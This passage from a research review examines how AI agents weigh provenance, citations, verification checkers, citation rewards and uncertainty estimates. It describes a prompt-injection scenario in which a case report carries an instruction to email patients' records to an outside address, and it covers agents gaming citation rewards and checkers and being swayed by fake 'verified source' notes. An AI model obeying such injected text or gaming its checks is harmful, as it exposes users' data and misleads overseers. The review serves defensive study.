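|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
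| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

Failure rates ranged from 29 to 96 percent for seven of the twelve models and from 0 to 5 percent for the other five. Those five also accepted 79 to 100 percent of the controls, so they weren't simply refusing to commit. Sonnet's 79 percent probably understates its ability, because 13 of its 20 rejections mentioned the placeholder web addresses, and it accepted 94 of the 96 controls under a plainer prompt.

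Among the six models that failed most often, 79 percent of the overconfident answers cited agreement between several sources. But when one of the pages repeating the figure had an editor's note that the figure was unverified and came from one unsupported source, no model failed more than 4 percent of the cases.

### When only the links change

The weak-origin cases differ from the controls in wording as well as in links. A hobbyist who writes "it's just a hunch" reveals the weakness without an agent having to trace any citations. To isolate the effect of the links, Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of cases in which every page used the same neutral style and only two citations differed within each pair. The pages all led back to a single registry entry in one version and to two independent entries in the other.

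Of the twelve models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus were much more likely to present a claim as established when it had two origins instead of one. GPT-5.5 did so for 4 percent of claims with one origin and 93 percent of claims with two. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers tested separately, went from 18 to 99 percent. Haiku and Sonnet had almost never failed the weak-origin cases, but they accepted most claims with a shared origin once the wording was neutral. Their earlier success must have come mainly from judging the text of the weak page itself.

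A model can reasonably accept a claim based on one registry entry, but it is worrying that a second, independent entry made so little difference to most models. One possible innocent explanation for the four models that accepted at least 98 percent of claims in both versions is that they detected the links but required so little evidence that one neutral-sounding entry was enough. When the researchers rewrote the origins as notes whose writers called the figure a personal guess, no model accepted more than 4 percent of the claims, even when two people had guessed independently.

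### Recognising a weak origin and acting on it

Some models can identify a shared origin when asked but still disregard it when they answer. In the links-only test, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the single origin in 84 of 100 cases but presented 98 of the claims as established. GPT-4.1 identified it in 91 cases and presented 89 of the claims as established.

GPT-4o-mini had failed most often, so Jiao and colleagues gave it increasing amounts of help on 30 of the weak-origin cases. With the full citation graph, which shows which pages cite which, it still failed 22. With a list of the origins it failed 6, and with its own written diagnosis of the sourcing it failed 4. It failed none when the researchers gave it an explicit verdict, either by naming the type of source or by stating how strongly it could assert the claim.

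To use the graph, the model has to follow the links to the origin, judge that the origin is weak, and then tone down its answer. If it is given a verdict instead, it only has to do the last step.

GPT-4o shows the gap between recognising provenance and using it more clearly than GPT-4o-mini does. In a separate test that asked for a label, GPT-4o flagged 97 of 100 weak origins, but it failed 72 of 100 when it simply answered the question. GPT-4o-mini was also bad at recognising provenance, flagging only 23 of 100 weak origins in the labelling test.

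### Verdicts at the handoff

A model that recognises that evidence has a weak origin may not tell the next agent. Jiao and colleagues tested this by having one model read the pages and write a short briefing. An answering model wrote the final answer from the briefing, without seeing the pages. In the first three columns of results below, the same model did both jobs. In the last column, Claude Opus wrote the briefing and the verdict.

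| Answering model | Weak origins it flagged, of 100 | Failures with its own briefing | Failures with its own briefing and verdict | Failures with Opus's briefing and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict as a separate field cut its failures from 76 to 3, so its briefings had evidently left out most of what it could tell about the evidence's origins. With Opus's verdicts, the four models failed none of the 400 weak-origin cases and still accepted all 384 controls.

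The models followed wrong verdicts almost as consistently as correct ones. The researchers had a weaker model write the verdicts, and it labelled 41 of the 100 weak origins as independent sources. The four answering models presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 answers based on a wrong verdict, and in none of the 236 based on a correct one. As in the stricter version of the removal test, changing the field's value showed that the models were using its content.

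A fixed English sentence worked exactly as well as a JSON record, but free prose worked less well. When Opus had to explain in its briefing how the claim was sourced, the answering models again failed no weak-origin cases, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 controls because Opus sometimes added doubts of its own. These results don't show whether a number such as 0.8 would survive a handoff as well as these verdicts did.

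Developers have a financial reason to adopt this arrangement. At July 2026 prices, having Opus read the pages and write the verdicts cost $11.30 per 1,000 cases, and having a cheap model answer added 9 cents per 1,000. If ten agents need the same verdict, they can share the cost of one careful reading.

But the same deference can mislead models if anyone can write the verdict. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note saying a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In seven of the eight, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the note reversed 45 to 88 percent of the answers the model had got right without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no increase in wrong answers. In the five open-weight models, which developers can download and run, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and the "verified" wording had the most.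 In most of the eight models, a user who claimed to be an expert had less influence than the supposed source.

The note contained only an assurance that someone had checked, with no evidence. A retrieved web page could contain the same words, so a system that relies on verdicts needs some way to distinguish its own verdicts from those in the pages it retrieves.

### How far the benchmark carries over

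LaunderBench makes provenance easier to handle than most real tasks do. Its cases are synthetic and every link between pages is visible, whereas web publishers often copy without citing anyone. Each handoff also carries only one claim. In a report with 50 claims, a verdict could get separated from its sentence, as citations do in the research pipelines described earlier. The experiment's verdicts also had no option for a single reliable record that several pages repeat, which must be a common case.

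The failure rates also depend on which model wrote the cases. Claude Opus wrote the original 100. The same OpenAI and Google models were again the ones that failed on two further sets of 30, but their average failure rate fell from 67 percent to 31 percent on o3's set and 39 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The researchers collected the models' answers in June and July 2026, so the tests don't cover models released that autumn.

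A small test on real incidents suggests the same. Jiao and colleagues collected 20 documented cases of circular reporting, such as the story of Alan MacMasters, the supposed inventor of the electric toaster. When given pages that repeated the false claim, GPT-4o-mini presented it as established in 12 of the 20 cases, and Claude Opus did so in one. Adding a page that exposed the error reduced these counts to one and zero. For ten of the incidents, they instead added the unsourced Wikipedia edit in which the claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still accepted seven of the claims, treating the edit as another source supporting the claim. Opus's results partly reflect prior memory of some of these stories.

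### Copies without links

News outlets often repeat one another. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9 percent of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 closely matched an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since the sample covered only about 28 percent of the archive and the software can't detect thorough rewrites. Most of the matches came from news agencies, papers with the same owner, or licensed content.

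The same researchers tested whether models treat reprints as confirmation. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by either one news report or three identical reprints from different invented outlets. With three reprints instead of one report, the share of claims accepted rose from 6 to 71 percent for Llama 3.2 and from 21 to 90 percent for phi4, both small models that run on an ordinary computer. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93 percent after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64 to 76 percent, which could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports had different wording. This is sensible if different reporters wrote them, but not if someone paraphrased one story three times.

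Metales and colleagues then added a note saying that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story. The note had no significant effect on the two small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting the false claims, but it also stopped accepting true ones. A model that counted sources correctly would have treated three reprints like one report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted 64 percent of the false claims when given one report. It seems to have treated the note as a general warning, so a truthful remark about provenance can make a model reject accurate news.

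Software can avoid some of this by removing copies before the model sees them. In a simulated news stream, showing the four models one report from each group of copies lowered their acceptance of copied false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points and of true ones by at most 4.2 points. The detector compared text, however, and missed every article that a language model had reworded.

Paraphrases of one document can change models' answers more often than distinct documents do. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that contradicted their initial answers to yes-or-no questions on disputed topics. Distinct documents changed 63 to 68 percent of the answers, depending on the model, and paraphrases of a single document changed 70 to 77 percent. But when an answer did change, it took fewer distinct documents than paraphrases, about 1.3 to 1.5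 on average compared with 1.7 to 2.2.

Asking the model which document influenced it most doesn't help much. Naphade removed documents one at a time to find the one with the most influence, then asked Llama 3.1 70B to name it. The model was right on 26 percent of 200 questions, compared with about 11 percent expected from random guessing among about nine documents per question.

Groups of agents have the same difficulty with each other's statements. According to *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), the model making the decision gives extra weight to facts tagged as stated by many agents, even though those agents may all have read the same source.

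### Source names and credentials

The studies so far varied the links or the repetition. Others keep the content fixed and change the name attached to it. Early work suggested that models paid little attention to credibility. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models of the Llama 2 generation on questions with conflicting web evidence. According to *MillStone* (2025), relevance to the question mattered most. Later experiments found that names do influence models, sometimes heavily.

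Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, and both versions were equally plausible. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media accounts last. They also favoured popular sources, but academic titles made little difference.

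The size of the effect depends on the comparison. For Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, naming a government agency gave an advantage of about 30 percentage points over naming no source, but only 3 over naming a social media account.

Repetition could overturn the ranking. When two social media accounts contradicted a government agency in separate tables, preferences moved by 34 points on average, and all the models favored the accounts. Showing one account's table twice moved them by 30 points, although this added no source. Listing both accounts above a single table moved them by only 6. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text and very little to the number of sources. Schuster and colleagues found that telling models to ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough.

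Models also weigh a group's answers by who is said to be in the group. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) showed models the same yes-or-no answers attributed to groups of friends, experts or other language models. Answers attributed to human experts influenced the models more than those attributed to other models. The answers were right only half the time, so deferring to any group brought no benefit on average.

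*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of news stories, papers or products with essentially the same content but attributed to different real outlets, journals or shops. Several models strongly preferred certain sources, and the larger models mostly agreed with one another. The preferences also depended on the subject. When choosing papers for a seminar, models picked the one attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time if the topic was health and 19 percent if it was computer vision.

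In Song, Park and colleagues' *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), agents searched the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements but came from different sites, and rotated the results so that every item appeared in every position. Each of the 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others. All 12 favoured Walmart and ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. Among the most common sites, a typical favoured site gained 15 percentage points over an average one, and a typical avoided site lost 18.

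Agents sometimes chose a worse item because of the site it came from. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of them. Agents chose the worse item 68 percent of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from an avoided site, and 2 percent of the time when the sites were reversed. The researchers classified sites as favoured or avoided by what agents had chosen in the same runs, so part of this contrast may reflect real differences that the list of requirements missed, such as better descriptions.

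To rule out differences between the items themselves, the researchers swapped the site names on pairs of items and changed nothing else. For every model, the same item did better under the favoured name, by 2.5 to 65 percentage points. Hiding the names in the original search results weakened the preferences but didn't eliminate them, so the items themselves must account for some of the pattern.

### Sound judgment or bias?

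A preference for certain sources can be reasonable. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, the model had two equally plausible birth dates and no other evidence. A careful person in that position would trust a civil registry over an anonymous account. Choosing a medical journal for a health seminar also makes sense, because a journal's name is some evidence of who reviewed the paper.

Agents have less reason to rely on a shop's name when the page already gives the information they would infer from it. Song and colleagues noticed that agents justified choosing a favoured shop by saying it usually had low prices, although the listing gave no price. That inference is fair if the shop really is cheap. The researchers then added the same acceptable price to both products, so agents no longer needed to infer it. The favoured shop's share fell in all five models tested but still ranged from 59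 to 94 percent, so price was not the whole reason for the preference. Agents may also have expected other advantages, such as easier returns.

Some of the models' preferences also change with the wording, so they can't be tracking reliability very closely. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-Nano favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 percent of comparisons under its name but in only 53 percent under its account name on X. Models also responded differently when a source's age was given as a founding year instead of a number of years, and some favoured accounts with fewer followers. They were more consistent about a journal's h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite its recent articles.

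Political news is harder to judge. Khan and colleagues had models choose between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on 3,855 events. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles they chose. Telling the models not to be biased made little difference. Whether outlet names should affect the choice depends on how reliable each outlet is, which the experiment didn't measure. Khan and colleagues leave open whether such preferences are desirable.

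Song and colleagues also showed how one learning process can produce both good judgment and bias. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labeled with the name of a made-up shop. When one shop had the better product in 80 percent of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop's product 70 to 75 percent of the time even when both products were equally good. The shop's name had been a useful clue in training, and the models kept using it in the test, where it was no longer informative. Models trained with the two shops equally matched showed no such preference.

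Most of these studies show that a source's name changes an agent's choice, but not whether it makes the choice more accurate. Testing how removing source names affects accuracy would require questions with known answers and real sources of varying reliability. Kumar and Chopra used questions with known answers, but their figures for changed answers come from sources that were always wrong. Those figures show how much damage a misleading label can do, but little about the value of an accurate one.

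### What it means for an agent to ignore a source

Whether an agent uses provenance can depend on the form it takes. GPT-4o presented every claim as established whether the links led to one origin or two. That test alone would put A, the component's value to the agent, at zero. But adding a one-line verdict, which summarised the same kind of information as the links, to GPT-4o's own briefing raised its success on weak-origin cases from 24 to 97 percent, an A of 73 points.

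A component that traces pages to a common origin for human readers could therefore also help agents, if it states its conclusion in text the agents receive. The sentence "All five pages rely on one forum post" would warn a person and would probably make GPT-4o more careful too. A diagram of the links might help only the person, at least with older models. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to the links without being told the conclusion, so a display that doesn't help a cheap model may still help a stronger agent.

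## How are citations and provenance records reused to check, train and restrict agents?

Citations can affect what an agent does even if its model doesn't use them, because other software can. A program can compare a claim with the page it cites, reward a model in training for well-supported claims, or stop an agent from acting on text of doubtful origin. In the dizziness example, a checking program could open the trial report, find "24 of 200" and confirm the 12 percent figure before the physician sees the answer.

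### Checking a report claim by claim

*Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes a typical automatic checker. GPT-4.1 splits a long answer into self-contained claims, each paired with its cited source. Software fetches the source, cuts it into 512-token segments and selects the most relevant ones. Another model then judges whether any segment entails the claim.

An answer can pass a citation check and still be wrong. In an analysis of short answers from a small model, 6.2 percent had a correct citation but an incorrect answer. Another 7 percent cited a document that supported the answer but wasn't the one the test expected, so a checker that accepted only the expected document would have rejected these citations.

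If a citation fails, the system can try to repair it. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had two small models follow every claim with a document identifier and an exact quotation. The models often got a few words wrong, so in one version software replaced a faulty quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document. For Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, the match between the quotations and the expected evidence was 61.9 out of 100 with this repair and 12.8 without it. For Gemma 3 12B on biomedical questions, the match was lower with the repair (20.9) than without it (28.8).

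Deleting a poorly cited claim is simpler but may remove something true. *Citation Failure* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers from helpful answers with insufficient citations, and finds that models tend to cite too little. A system that deletes every poorly cited claim would remove claims from both kinds of answer.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Agents that run their own experiments need a different kind of check, because their numbers come from result files rather than web pages. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, built such a checker. They used papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. It rarely found overt cheating, such as results typed directly into the code. More often, the paper didn't match the work,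 as when one claimed 400 rounds of training but the logs showed 320.

The checker takes each number in the paper that has at least two significant digits (it skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years) and applies three tests:

1. It looks for the value in the agent's result files, allowing for rounding, so 0.8749 in the paper matches 0.87487 in a file.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label the value in the file.
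3. It repeats the comparison with ten nearby values that the paper doesn't report, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. The real value must score higher than all ten.

The score in the second test is |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|), where C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words labelling the value in the file. If C has six words, E has four and they share three, the score is 3 / √(7 × 6), or about 0.46. The checker certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the result.

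To validate the checker, annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers without seeing its verdicts. They set aside 45 as settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 had no source in the files. After adjusting for sampling, the researchers estimated that 81 percent of unsupported numbers were misattributed this way. For example, one paper reported a running time of 1.57 seconds as a multiplier.

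These errors defeat the obvious check, which is to search the files for the number:

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 158 of 158 | 50 of 53 |
| Checker by Alfaqeeh and colleagues | 78 of 158 | 7 of 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the best matches | about 150 of 158 | 19 of 53 |

Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92 percent) were traceable, but it missed half of the traceable numbers. In a final test on 60 numbers from papers the researchers had set aside, deleting every uncertified number would have removed 12 unsupported numbers and 19 supported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore recommend sending uncertified numbers to a person. They also suggest combining the checker with Claude, since 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted in a subset of the data were traceable.

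The researchers fixed the checker's main settings before anyone labelled a number, which makes the 92 percent figure more credible. But both annotators belonged to the research team, and one revised four labels after a consistency review. The results also cover only one benchmark. A certified number may still come from a badly designed experiment.

The checker works out the link between each number and its result, so it doesn't need a footnote or other display. It does need descriptive labels in the result files, because a value stored as "half_chain_entropy_bits" is much easier to match with a sentence about entropy than one stored as "x7". Such labels would also help human auditors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also advise developers to have software insert numbers into the paper directly from the result files, which would prevent most of the misattributions they found.

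### A record for every claim

Rasheed and colleagues propose a graph that would store these links while the agent works, so that a checker wouldn't have to reconstruct them. For the dizziness figure, a source entry would hold the trial's web address, the relevant excerpt and the retrieval time. A reasoning entry would hold the step from 24 of 200 to 12 percent, the type of inference and the name of the model that made it. A claim entry would hold the final sentence and its place in the report. A link can be marked "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite".

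Rasheed and colleagues call an agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, without rerunning experiments or piecing together the reasoning from logs. They propose measuring coverage, soundness and the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports. If the sources disagree on four points and the agent reports only one, the last score is 0.25, but someone must find all four disagreements to calculate it.

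The proposal also calls for checking claims during writing and blocking unverified ones from the final output. The results on misattributed numbers suggest that these checks should not be too strict, since a cautious checker would block many sound claims. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate their measures with an example in which the graph achieves perfect scores, but the example is constructed and does not test a working system.

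Software can use the provenance graph directly, but a person needs some kind of display. A list of the two or three passages behind a claim might be more useful to that person than a diagram of every connection.

### Rewards for supported citations

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Developers of search agents often reward only a correct final answer, so an agent that guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that checks every clue.

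Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, added a reward for evidence. They trained agents on puzzles with several linked clues and had a model break each puzzle into separate factual statements. An attempt satisfies a statement if the final response names the people or things involved, the cited pages support the statement, and a chain of other supported statements connects it to the answer. The reward is:

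R = (1 − α) × O + α × O × C

O is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the reward for a wrong answer is 0 regardless of its citations. C is the share of statements the attempt satisfies, divided by the highest share for any attempt at the same puzzle. The weight α was 0.3 in the main experiments. If a correct attempt satisfies 5 of 10 statements and the best attempt satisfies 8, C is 0.625 and the reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.625, or about 0.89.

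The table averages the published scores of a 4-billion-parameter model on four tests of difficult web searches.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3 |
| Correct answers only (α = 0) | 28.7 |
| Evidence reward with α = 0.3 | 36.6 |
| Evidence reward with α = 0.5 | 32.4 |
| α = 0.3, without the requirement to connect to the answer | 31.9 |
| α = 0.3, with evidence also rewarded when the answer is wrong | 27.1 |

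Removing the evidence reward lowered scores by about 8 points. Rewarding only correct answers left the model slightly worse than before training on these tests, which allowed longer searches than the training had. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained this way learned to settle on an answer from the last few clues without checking the rest.

This is good evidence that a reward involving citations can make an agent more capable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the citations. Setting α to zero also removes the reward for addressing every clue, which may account for much of the gain. An experiment that kept the list of clues and dropped only the check against cited pages would separate the two effects.

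A second research agent seems to have gained little from its citation reward. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long reports, mainly by scoring them against criteria that changed during training. A smaller reward for citations was:

r = 0.6 × F + 0.4 × V

V is the share of citations that point to a source the agent retrieved. F is the average score across all claims. Each claim's score combines support (1 for full, 0.5 for partial, 0 for none) with relevance (1 or 0) by dividing twice their product by their sum. A claim with a relevant source that gives partial support therefore scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67.

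Shao and colleagues split one training run into two branches, with and without the citation reward, and report that the two performed comparably. In their main run, they used the reward only for the first 650 steps. Because the branches shared their earlier training, the comparison suggests that the agent could do without the reward later in training, but it doesn't show that the reward never helped.

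In both projects the model has to write citations that software can read, but whether anyone sees them as links makes no difference. This complicates the removal test, because hiding a finished agent's footnotes might leave its success unchanged and suggest an A of zero, even if citations helped improve the agent during training.

### Citing before answering

Asking a model for evidence can also change its answer, particularly if it gives the evidence before answering. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that models do worse with long inputs even when they can recite the relevant evidence word for word, with accuracy falling by 24.2 percent in one case. It proposes having the model recite the evidence, then answer from a new, shorter prompt containing only that evidence and the question. This raised GPT-4o's results on RULER, a set of long-text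 tests, by up to 4 percent.

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, also conclude that citing helps models reason. They hid facts in long texts, such as a line showing that Stuart is vegan, and asked questions that depended on them, such as who cannot eat brandade, a fish dish. One prompt asked only for the answer, and another also asked for the supporting line numbers. The second prompt's example format puts the line numbers first, so the model can use them when it answers. That prompt also told models to reply "NA" if the text didn't contain the answer, so the two prompts differ in more than citing.

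Requiring models to cite seems to lower their accuracy very little, at least on short texts. With about 2,000 tokens of text, all the leading models that Banerjee and colleagues tested gave the right answer and cited the right lines in at least 98 percent of trials, so the requirement can't have lowered their accuracy by more than 2 points.

*C²-Cite* (2026), by contrast, reports that a model trained on answers with citations gave less correct answers than one trained on the same data without them. The paper suggests that bare markers such as [3] distract the model from the content. Its method gives each marker information about the document it stands for. Removing that information lowered correctness from 13.8 to 8.5 on questions with many answers and from 10.7 to 9.6 on questions that need a long explanation. Citation markers may therefore help or hurt depending on how much information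 they give the model.

Models may also do worse on simple questions when they have to give citations. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that their models often left out citations on yes-or-no questions, and that the higher scores on those questions disappeared once software enforced citing. They think the original scores were inflated. But the strict format may have interfered with answering, especially since one version discarded any output that still broke the format after repeated attempts.

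Developers could avoid this interference by adding citations after the answer is written, but then the citations can't improve the answer. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) found that adding citations afterwards covers more claims, while citing during writing is more precise but slower. The paper compared the quality of the citations, not the accuracy of the answers.

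Evidence can improve a model's answer during generation only if the model can read it as text before answering. A person could read the same text, but the gain doesn't depend on anyone seeing it.

### Source labels as permissions

Provenance can also limit what an agent is allowed to do. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in web pages or emails that an agent may read. Suppose the physician's agent has to summarise 500 case reports and email the summary to a colleague, and one report contains an instruction to send the patients' records to an outside address. A model may wrongly treat that instruction as part of its task.

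Software can defend against this by labelling all outside text as untrusted and passing the label on to anything derived from it. Before a sensitive action, the software checks the labels on the information the action would use. The colleague's address came from the physician, so the email can go out. The other address came from a case report, so the software blocks the message or asks the physician to approve it. The defence works even if the model that read the report follows the instruction in it.

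Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built such a system, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model plans the task from the user's request alone. A second model reads untrusted text but can't use any tools. Software carries out the plan and tracks where each value came from. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office tasks, the system completed 77 percent of tasks with its security guarantees, while an undefended agent completed 84 percent.

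In the removal test, the labels have an A of about -7 points when nobody is attacking. Some of the loss is hard to avoid, because a user may legitimately ask an agent to follow instructions in an email, and a system that plans without reading the email can't know what those instructions are. The labels are easier to justify if attacks are common or a single successful attack would do serious harm.

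The labels are safer outside the text the model reads, because an attacker could imitate a written label, like the "verified source" notes described earlier. People need to see a label only when the software asks for approval. The request should then show where the address came from, because the physician can't make a sensible decision without knowing that.

Source labels restrict actions and don't establish truth. A false dizziness figure planted in a case report could still reach the summary.

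### Passing the checker without helping the reader

Once a citation score affects training, an agent may learn to raise the score in ways that don't help people. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited web addresses, so that an agent can't succeed by citing everything it finds. They also require evidence to be connected to the answer. When they removed this requirement, their agents learned to collect facts that satisfied individual statements but had nothing to do with the answer. Shao and colleagues mention agents copying retrieved text word for word to improve their citation scores. The project's changing criteria can penalise this copying once it appears.

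The formulas still have some gaps. Zhang and colleagues' judge compares each statement with the combined content of all the cited pages, so an agent could earn the full reward even if every link were beside the wrong claim. A reader who followed the nearest link would then find no support for the claim. In Shao and colleagues' formula, a claim that needs no citation gets full marks without one. A report with nine such claims and one important claim linked to a real page that doesn't support it would score 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. The citation reward alone would not discourage such padding, though the other rewards probably would.

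Rewarding the number of citations would be worse. Onweller and colleagues compared three providers and found that the more citations a provider's models gave, the smaller the share that supported their claims. Three providers are too few to establish a cause, but there is no reason to assume that more citations mean better support.

Checking only a few prominent claims creates a similar weakness. In the benchmark of AI-written papers, the official judge rated Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly as one of the two OpenAI agents, but the automatic checker certified only 14 percent of the Claude agent's numbers and 63 percent of that OpenAI agent's. The judge applied only two or three criteria about the origin of numbers to each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the Claude agent reported its headline numbers correctly while many of its other numbers were hard to trace, though they haven't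 confirmed this. Training against such a judge would reward this pattern, although nothing indicates that the agent was trying to fool the judge.

Agents could also fool the automatic checker if developers trained them to pass it, because the agents write the result files it relies on. An agent could add a file that repeats the paper's numbers with suitable labels. A log that the agent can't edit would make this harder.

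None of these training experiments measured whether people could check the resulting reports more quickly or accurately. Rasheed and colleagues suggest having software count the steps and sources behind each claim, as a cheap substitute for timing experts. But a link to a forty-page trial report would get the same count as a link to the one sentence that contains the cited figure, even though the report takes longer to check. A developer who trained an agent to lower the count could get shorter records that take people just as long to verify.

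## How do agents use uncertainty signals?

An agent working through 500 case reports overnight will handle some badly. If it can estimate its chance of being right on each report, it can finish the easy ones alone and leave the doubtful ones for the physician. This works only if the estimate is informative and something in the system acts on it, and recent experiments have found problems with both.

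### Where the number comes from

Suppose the agent has to record whether a patient's dizziness began before or after the patient started taking the drug. It could get a confidence value for its answer in four ways.

Software can read the probability the model assigned to the token "after", say 0.85. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates these probabilities anyway, but many companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal them. Software can also ask the model the same question ten times and count the answers. If eight say "after", the confidence is 0.8. This multiplies the computation needed for every step, and a model that makes the same mistake each time will look certain. Self-rating, in which the model states its own confidence, needs only one call and works with any model, but the ratings tend to be too high. Developers can also train an estimator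 on past answers marked right or wrong, which requires labelled examples and usually access to the model's internals.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) concludes that self-rating is the only practical option for agents built on closed commercial models. That seems too strong for short tasks, since repeated sampling takes time and money but doesn't require special access to the model.

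A single number also may not show why an agent is unsure. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because the shop sells many similar shirts or because the user never gave a size. Matsnev therefore has the model report both its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request, and software asks the user a question when the uncertainty about the request is too high. In a household simulation where half of the instructions were incomplete, this raised the score for asking at the right times by 73 percent over a prompt for a single number, averaged over five models.

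### What the number can decide

An agent with low confidence can search for more evidence, ask the user, retry the step, defer to a person or a stronger model, or stop without answering. The best choice depends partly on why the agent is unsure. For example, a search may resolve doubt about what a clinical trial found, but if the agent doesn't know which of two drugs a physician meant, it has to ask.

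Whether an agent should defer also depends on who can help. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that an agent should defer to an expert when the expert's advantage outweighs the drawbacks of asking. These aren't always the cases the agent is least sure of, because the expert may do no better on those.

Questions also take up people's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how many failed searches an agent should tolerate before it interrupts someone. In one example, the agent should ask immediately if submitting a question costs 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

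### A rule for acting or asking

Suppose success is worth B, an error costs L, and asking costs k but always leads to success. If the agent's chance of succeeding alone is p, then:

Value of acting alone = pB − (1 − p)L

Value of asking = B − k

Acting alone is at least as good when pB − (1 − p)L ≥ B − k. Moving the terms around gives (1 − p)(B + L) ≤ k, so the agent should act alone when:

1 − p ≤ k / (B + L)

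B + L is the difference in value between getting the task right and getting it wrong. With B = 10, L = 40 and k = 5, the limit on the chance of error (1 − p) is 5/50 = 0.1, so the agent should act alone when p is 0.9 or more. At p = 0.95, acting alone is worth 7.5 and asking is worth 5. At p = 0.8, acting alone is worth 0 and asking is still worth 5.

Overconfidence can make an agent act when it should ask. Suppose success is worth 10, failure is worth −40 and asking is worth 5, so the agent should act alone only when its chance of success is above 0.9. If it reports 0.95 on tasks where it succeeds 75 percent of the time, it acts alone and averages 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5 per task, when asking would have given it 5. Overconfidence does no harm here if the reported and true chances are on the same side of 0.9. An agent that reports 0.85 when its true chance is 0.6 will still ask.

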